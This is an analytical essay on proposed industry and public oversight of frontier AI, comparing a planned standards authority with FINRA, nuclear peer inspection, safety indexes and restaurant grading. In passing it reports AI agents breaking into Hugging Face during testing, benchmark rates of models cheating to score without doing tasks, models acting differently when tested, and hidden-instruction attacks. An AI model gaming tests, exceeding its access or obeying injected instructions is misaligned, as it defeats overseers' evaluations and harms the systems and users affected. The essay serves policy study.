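Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for such a body on 14 July 2026. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* takes as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Models below the threshold are exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.
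2. Developers of frontier-class models voluntarily share each new one for review, up to thirty days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States, whatever country it comes from.
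5. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

The industry would provide most of the body's funding, because good testers are expensive and large tests need a lot of computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board. The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would build tests that developers had not seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

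The plan describes the dangers testers should look for but lets the new body decide what counts as a pass. It also focuses on the period just before release. A week after Hassabis published it, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and a review of finished models would have come too late to prevent that.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger role for government. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

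### From a federal plan to a private one

The Trump administration was already considering something close to Hassabis's idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA, according to unnamed people quoted in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers wanted predictability because in June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed another at the government's request. The proposal would also have given Wall Street firms a part in setting the standards. These firms worry about attacks on their computers and have money at risk, so they have an interest in stricter testing.

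The law explicitly allows the SEC to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (Fortune, 2026). That authority covers the securities markets, so a compulsory body for AI models would probably need a new law.

The federal plan then stalled. 李 gives the fullest account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

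Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a joint body before Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slower pace of development, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks publicly three days after the essay, eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

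According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about the center's expertise and funding.

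People discussed as possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but METR is one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI from inside. If Barnes took the post, the authority would need a rule to keep her out of decisions about which auditors to accredit.

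By early December reports differed on whether the authority had launched, so it is safest to judge it as a plan. The detailed accounts date from September and rely on unnamed people, and Stan wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified them. CNA's list of the milestones that companies agreed with the White House on 3 December covers each company's own controls, auditor and board. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies were still calling for tighter guardrails on 30 November.

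The same companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The forum publishes guidance on testing and helps members share information about threats, but it cannot penalise them. The new authority would have to do something the forum cannot. Someone who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution.

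### FINRA and the agency above it

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 600,000 brokers. Members' fees supply most of its budget of over $1 billion a year. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong, so a firm cannot escape a strict rule by leaving FINRA.

Two features of FINRA limit the industry's control. Its by-laws require public governors, who have no significant business ties to brokers, to outnumber industry governors on the board. These public governors represent investors only loosely, because the board appoints them and investors cannot vote them out. The SEC provides the stronger check. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the commission, which publishes them for comment and can reject those that conflict with securities law. A contested rule can take up to 240 days, although some minor changes take effect at once. Such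 a slow process would be awkward for tests that Hassabis wants to update every quarter, unless the public agency approved only the level of safety and left the tests to specialists.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and brokers, and expulsion usually ends their business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then a record, for failures that included misleading customers. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to expel a firm without government review. An industry-run AI authority with the legal power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection.

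The evidence on how well FINRA protects investors is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the disciplinary records of American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people for life, but it left many offenders in the industry. The study does not show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes the records.

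Supervision by a public agency did not prevent serious failures either. FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, also failed to act in time, even though its inspector general later found that some of its staff had suspected Stanford since 1997.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

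American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had just told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends roughly two weeks watching operators, maintenance crews and managers at work, then writes a report and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's leaders. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives the grades of every utility by name, so competitors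 and colleagues in the room learned whose plants had done badly.

Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, since what they admit to a visiting engineer will not appear in a newspaper. But it also prevents people living near a plant from seeing its grade. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could withhold its copies of INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

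Financial incentives reinforce the embarrassment. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects the plants it covers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute if an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own liability cover, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their reactors. AI developers have no such pool, and because insurers will cover only a tiny part of a catastrophic loss, premiums cannot yet put the same pressure on them.

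INPO's peer pressure still needed a regulator behind it. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board while the reactors were off and the company was losing money, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

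By the industry's figures, a typical reactor in 1980 had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours it ran, roughly a year of operation. By the late 1990s the figure was below one. Over the same two decades, the fleet's output rose from 56 to 88 per cent of the maximum possible. No American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every utility joined and there are no similar plants without inspections to compare. The NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained experience, and several troubled plants closed. Owners also had a reason to prevent shutdowns because they lose money whenever a reactor stops. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved,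 at plants that states had moved from regulated prices to competitive markets. INPO and the NRC also missed at least one serious problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant they had both inspected regularly. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

AI developers also compete with one another more than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s. Most utilities then were local monopolies, so one could teach another to run a reactor better without losing customers. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies had more trade secrets to protect. It wanted the institute to be separate from the industry's main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the companies set up their safety centre within that group. AI developers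 compete at least as closely as oil companies do, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI to assess its safety would also learn a lot about its other work.

### Who decided how safe a reactor should be

INPO's inspectors judge whether a plant follows good practice, but the NRC set the level of danger that the plant's neighbours should have to accept. It did so in 1986, after several years of public meetings and comment. The president appoints the NRC's members and the Senate confirms them.

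Its policy statement contains two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Americans then faced a risk from other accidents of about 5 in 10,000 a year, so:

0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year.

The second objective applies the same 0.1 per cent to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles. The risk of dying of cancer from other causes was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit was about 2 in a million a year.

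The figure of 0.1 per cent reflects a judgement that a power station should add almost nothing to the dangers its neighbours already face. No engineering study could have produced that judgement, but engineers can use it to work out what the plant must achieve. Suppose a severe accident would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing a given neighbour. The limit then allows such an accident no more than once in 20,000 years of operation (5 in 10 million divided by 1 in 100). Designers can use this frequency to decide how many backup pumps they need, and inspectors can check whether the pumps work.

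The division is less clear in practice. The NRC treated the objectives as aims for its rules as a whole, not as a test each plant had to pass. There is also too little operating experience to confirm that plants meet them. The commission uses a simpler benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. About a hundred reactors running for 45 years provide only about 4,500 years of operation, so a fleet with twice that accident rate would still have about a 40 per cent chance of having no such accident. The commission therefore has to rely on calculations based on the failure rates of individual parts.

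AI developers have no comparable calculation. One of their largest risks is deliberate misuse, such as criminals using a model to attack a hospital, which is closer to sabotage than to equipment failure. The NRC's 1986 statement excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk.

The nuclear limit would not suit AI even if the measurements existed. A reactor's limit protects a few thousand neighbours, but a widely used model could harm almost anyone. Applied to 8 billion people, an annual limit of 5 in 10 million on each person's risk of death would allow an average of 4,000 deaths a year. It would also allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone, because the risk to each person is the same. Many people would think the second much worse. Whoever sets a limit for AI has to decide how to treat disasters that kill many people at once.

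### What the AI plan leaves out

| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Utilities | Probably the developers |
| Who must join | Nearly all brokers, by law | All plant operators in practice | Undecided |
| Who sets or approves the level | The SEC, under securities law | The NRC | No public body |
| Main sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A bad grade among peers, higher premiums | Not yet set out |
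| Public agency behind it | SEC | NRC | None |

The companies have copied FINRA's funding model, but FINRA also has a law that requires brokers to join and an agency that reviews its rules, and the body they plan has neither. They may hope to add these later, as Hassabis proposed. North American electric utilities formed a reliability council after a blackout in 1965, and its standards remained voluntary for decades. It took another blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, for Congress to provide for compulsory standards in 2005. The voluntary standards gave legislators something ready to adopt.

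Until then, the authority would depend on its members' willingness to accept unfavourable findings. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She said they also need, among other things, measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty on companies to fix what testers find. The authority's reported tasks cover measurement and perhaps disclosure, but nothing reported so far would oblige a developer to fix a problem.

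A purely private body may also be unable to coordinate a slowdown in development, the most valuable item on Hassabis's list. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. American courts have protected some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. Three AI companies acting without a supervising agency would not have that protection unless Congress or the antitrust authorities provided it.

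### Five questions for a new regulator

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy ask what would make an AI version of FINRA trustworthy. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They support the general idea but raise five unresolved questions, about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They wrote in July, when the government was still expected to take part, and most of the questions are harder to answer without it.

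One proposal compares industry funding of a standards body with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. To protect the body's independence, the proposal would separate three jobs and fund each separately: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the shared testing equipment, and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the equipment, but no industry money should influence the specifications.

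This is affordable because specifications cost far less than tests. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a twentieth of FINRA's budget. Finding a neutral funder is harder. Congress can cut a budget when a decision annoys a powerful company, and some of the largest donors to AI safety made their money from AI. A compulsory levy might be the best compromise. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay a fee that supports the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. A levy would not strictly meet the principle of neutral funding, because the money still comes from firms that must follow the rules, but a company that dislikes a rule cannot withhold its payment.

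The same separation would help with accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on developers' own tests or on assessors they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If the developers' authority decides who may audit its founders, a strict auditor could lose its accreditation as well as a client.

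Any standards body that sees every developer's models before release would be a target for foreign spies, and some of its findings might need to be classified. FINRA never had to handle either problem. A private authority would need the government's help to screen its staff and protect secrets, so even its founders would have a reason to want a federal partner.

The planned authority does better on talent. Industry can pay salaries and supply computing power that public bodies often cannot, which is the strongest argument for Hassabis's funding model. The authority's access to models is less certain. Developers now decide for each release whether to give testers access, and they require confidentiality agreements. A membership contract could guarantee access, but a developer that expected a damaging result might give up its membership, which a broker cannot do.

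The difficulty of measuring safety limits every version of the plan. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous less than once in ten million sessions, testers would need about 30 million sessions without a failure, or a million a day for the whole thirty-day review. Even then, the result would hold only if the test sessions resembled real use and the model did not behave differently when it detected that it was being tested. According to the paper, a certificate issued at one moment also means little for a system that keeps changing.

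The body's weakest point is its legitimacy. The authors expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies judge international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Bogen and her colleagues made a related criticism in a September paper for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) summarises their argument that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. A body with limited staff may reasonably begin with catastrophes, but if the developers alone choose its agenda, it may never get to the other harms.

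### Capture and barriers to entry

A standard-setter is captured when it comes to serve those it is meant to judge. The September paper also warned of capture, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to competitors writing them, eNCA reports. Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have an obvious commercial interest in the argument.

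A few experts employed in an industry can misuse the authority of even a respected standards body with a broad membership, as happened at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose code governed boiler safety. In 1971 the society answered a question about a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A volunteer who was an executive of the leading manufacturer had helped draft the question, and another volunteer, whose company later came under the same ownership, drafted the answer. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the answer to tell customers that a product from a new competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although its leaders had not known what the volunteers were doing.

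An AI authority run by three competitors would offer more opportunities for this. It would decide which benchmarks define a "frontier-class" model, and a small change in a threshold could bring a rival into the scheme or leave it out. Hassabis's exemption protects start-ups only until they become serious competitors. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would find it especially hard to meet a duty to fix vulnerabilities after release, because they cannot recall copies that people already have. That may be a good reason to test such models more carefully before release, but companies that sell access to closed models should not make that decision alone.

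According to 李, the working group does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, although the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, ETV Bharat reports. His refusal weakens the case that the authority would improve safety, as well as its claim to be fair. If Meta stays out and gains customers by releasing models faster, the members will face pressure to relax the standards or leave.

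## Public grades from outside raters

Outsiders can grade a company like Meta even if it refuses to join an industry standards body. Several non-profits and universities publish scores for AI developers' safety or openness. The companies never agreed to these raters' criteria. The raters have no legal powers, so they can penalize a company only by damaging its reputation.

An outside rater's grades can work as a standard. The rater chooses the criteria and scale, gathers evidence and publishes the results side by side, so a company with a low grade has to explain why a competitor did better. If journalists, staff or legislators start using the grades, companies have a reason to meet criteria that no law requires them to meet.

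### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of the index since December 2024. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

The institute chose 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release, and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Its staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent companies a survey about matters that developers rarely make public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek,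 Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts assigned the grades. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. For example, grades of B, C+ and C would give (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.43, which is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The overall score is the average of the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth whether it has four indicators or ten. The institute published many of the reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the seven reviewers agreed.

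Reviewers graded against an absolute scale, so every company could have earned an A. The institute says even the best companies are far from adequate, but it has not named the grade a developer would need to continue its work.

### Four editions of grades

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
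| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The three leading companies' scores improved during 2025 and have hardly changed since. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little, because its score was only 0.02 below the boundary and the institute still gives it a C+ in one line of its text. Scoring 0.12 higher in a single domain would have kept OpenAI at C+.

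xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is more informative, but it has several possible causes. In 2026, the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use. Reviewers gave xAI an F in that domain and criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey.

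No company earned an A in any domain, and none did better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers harshly criticized companies that had weakened their promises to pause, and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless kept its C+ overall and received the highest grade for its framework. One serious failing can have little effect on an average, and a company that weakens its promises can stay in first place if its competitors' promises are even weaker.

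### Four raters, different rankings

SaferAI, the French non-profit where most of Stelling's team worked, scores only the frontier safety frameworks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators on matters such as the origin of training data, the computing power used and how people use the finished model. A third rater, AI Lab Watch (2025), concentrated on measures against catastrophic risk. All three scored these five companies in the second half of 2025:

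| | AI Safety Index, July | SaferAI, July | AI Lab Watch, July | Transparency Index, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 27% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 17% | 35 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C- | 20% | 21% | 41 |
| Meta | D | 22% | 5% | 31 |
| xAI | D | 18% | 3% | 14 |

All four raters put Anthropic first, and three put xAI last. They disagreed about the companies in between, and the published weights explain much of the disagreement.

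SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Google DeepMind third and Meta fifth. A quarter of SaferAI's total score depended on how well a framework identifies risks. Meta scored 33 per cent on this and Google DeepMind 17, according to the scores reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). That difference put Meta 4 points ahead, twice its final lead. Google DeepMind did slightly better at covering known risks, and both companies scored zero for their plans to look for unknown ones, so Meta's advantage came from risk modelling, or describing step by step how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The weights imply that Meta scored about 70 per cent for this and Google DeepMind about 25. Without the risk modelling criteria, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta.

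OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed places for a different reason. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 4 points ahead, and 2.7 of those points came from a category for boosting safety research, weighted at 14 per cent. OpenAI shared much more information about risks, but that category was weighted at only 8 per cent. AI Lab Watch had no category for governance. SaferAI gave governance a quarter of the total weight, and OpenAI scored 38 per cent on it to Google DeepMind's 16, as the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) records. This gap accounted for 5.5 points of OpenAI's 13-point lead in SaferAI's ratings.

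The Transparency Index differs most from the safety grades on companies that disclose a lot about their technology and little about safety. DeepSeek scored 32 on the index, just above Meta, although it came second to last in the 2026 safety grades. It publishes technical papers and lets anyone download its models, but it has no safety framework or published whistleblowing policy. IBM scored 95, more than twice Anthropic's score. This shows that IBM is unusually open about how it builds models, which is useful to researchers and customers, but it doesn't show whether the models are safe.

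How high a company scores depends even more on the standard raters use. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, compared companies' policies with 42 practices that the British government had suggested. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind 75 and Meta 48. SaferAI's marks are much lower because it used the standards of industries like aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers who gave the 2026 safety grades worked from SaferAI's indicators when they judged frameworks, and they gave Anthropic a B-. Anthropic had revised its framework since SaferAI gave it 35 per cent, but reviewers could easily give those two grades to much the same document.

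### What a company publishes and what it does

All four raters depended mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough. Stelling and colleagues warn that they record whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is, so a company could raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework.

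Companies earn some of the credit in their safety grades by cooperating with the rater. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, full marks on that indicator would add at most 4.3 / 10 / 6 = 0.07 to the overall score, which would have been enough to lift xAI from an F to a D-. The indicator is defensible because the survey asks about important matters, such as whether a company's outside testers have financial ties to it. But a reader who sees an F probably assumes it describes how dangerous a company's products are.

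Testing the models avoids some of these problems. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, two Claude models 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Google did best on another benchmark, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an Nvidia model.

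One of Google's models did badly on the first benchmark and a different one did best on the second, so a single letter grade for the whole company hides differences that a customer would want to know about. But behavioural tests cannot show whether a company would stop a dangerous training run or punish an employee who complained.

### Who the raters represent

Different constituencies judge the same organisation by different criteria, and the Future of Life Institute belongs to one that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Another of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. A developer that thinks a ban would be harmful therefore loses credit for a political disagreement, even if its safety work is excellent.

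The institute's choice of domains also reflects its concerns. It grades existential safety as a separate domain but has no domain for AI's effects on jobs or racial discrimination. A civil rights group might do the reverse, and neither choice would be a technical mistake.

The institute's funding could create conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was an early donor. There is no sign that either connection affected the grades. xAI received an F, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also ranked Anthropic first. Gray Swan has a closer connection to a company it rates, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has chaired OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models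 did badly in the tracker.

Raters can partly answer these objections by publishing how they reached their scores. SaferAI published a score, a supporting quotation and its reasoning for each of 780 judgements, so a company or critic can challenge any of them. A reader who thinks risk modelling has too much weight can change the weight and recalculate the ranking. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers set their own weights in private.

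### What the grades have changed

The clearest evidence that companies respond to raters comes from what they disclose. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first Transparency Index, in October 2023. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average fell to 41 in December 2025, but the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not strictly comparable. The big American developers clustered in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

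The safety grades have had a similar but smaller effect. Five leading companies took part in the survey for the December 2025 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called their participation "a win for transparency". Five companies also took part in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

It is harder to show that a grade changed how a company operates. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index with a published whistleblowing policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had one too. The institute had pressed for this, but California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, had also come into force in January 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments on pausing, although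 the index had been grading them for more than a year.

Mistral, which ranked last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, and some safeguards, such as monitoring users, are hard to apply to them. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored higher.

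No customer, investor or insurer has publicly attributed a decision to one of these grades. Buyers would have trouble using them because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its business readers, the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Employees and legislators are therefore a more promising audience than customers, especially as AI developers compete hard for staff.

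If grades did start to matter, companies would have more reason to tailor what they do to the rater's indicators. The easiest way would be to write policies that score well, whether or not they follow them. The 2026 reviewers already found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their own policies. A rater can make this kind of tailoring harder by changing the indicators, but then it can no longer compare one year's grades with the next.

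### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reports. Restaurants are also the subject of the best-known study of public grades. In January 1998, after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene cards for restaurant windows. County inspectors had long scored kitchens out of 100, but few diners saw the results. The cards showed an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

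The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Hygiene scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie calculated that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, and concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

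In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result with more data and cast serious doubt on it. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Illness would have fallen afterwards anyway, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Higher hygiene scores are not conclusive either, because an inspector who knows that 89 means a B may be tempted to give 90. The study is still good evidence that customers and restaurants pay attention to a visible grade, but not that the grades prevented illness.

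Los Angeles also had conditions that AI raters lack. Diners saw the grade card at the door, just before deciding where to eat, and they were the people who would fall ill. An AI customer sees no grade when opening a chatbot, and much of the worst harm would fall on other people. Diners who saw a C could usually find an A nearby, while the highest-graded AI developer has a C+. Officials graded the restaurants and could inspect kitchens unannounced, whereas the reviewers for the AI Safety Index had to grade four of the nine companies without even a completed questionnaire.

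## Private verifiers approved by the state

Los Angeles used its own inspectors to grade restaurants. Few governments employ enough AI specialists to inspect a frontier developer this way, partly because industry pays these specialists far more. A government can instead approve private assessors and rely on their findings. If the law also required developers to give them access, these assessors would see much more than outside raters do. California and Illinois passed laws on private assessment in 2026, though neither law went as far as the theory proposes.

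### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their scheme, companies would buy regulation from private firms:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum number of injuries per million miles.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
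3. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its customers follow them.
5. The government compares results across regulators and withdraws the licence of any whose customers miss the target.

A government can count the injuries a car causes even if it cannot judge the car's software. Public officials, not the companies, would set a target for how much danger is acceptable, and private regulators would compete to meet it cheaply, for example by replacing paperwork with automatic monitoring.

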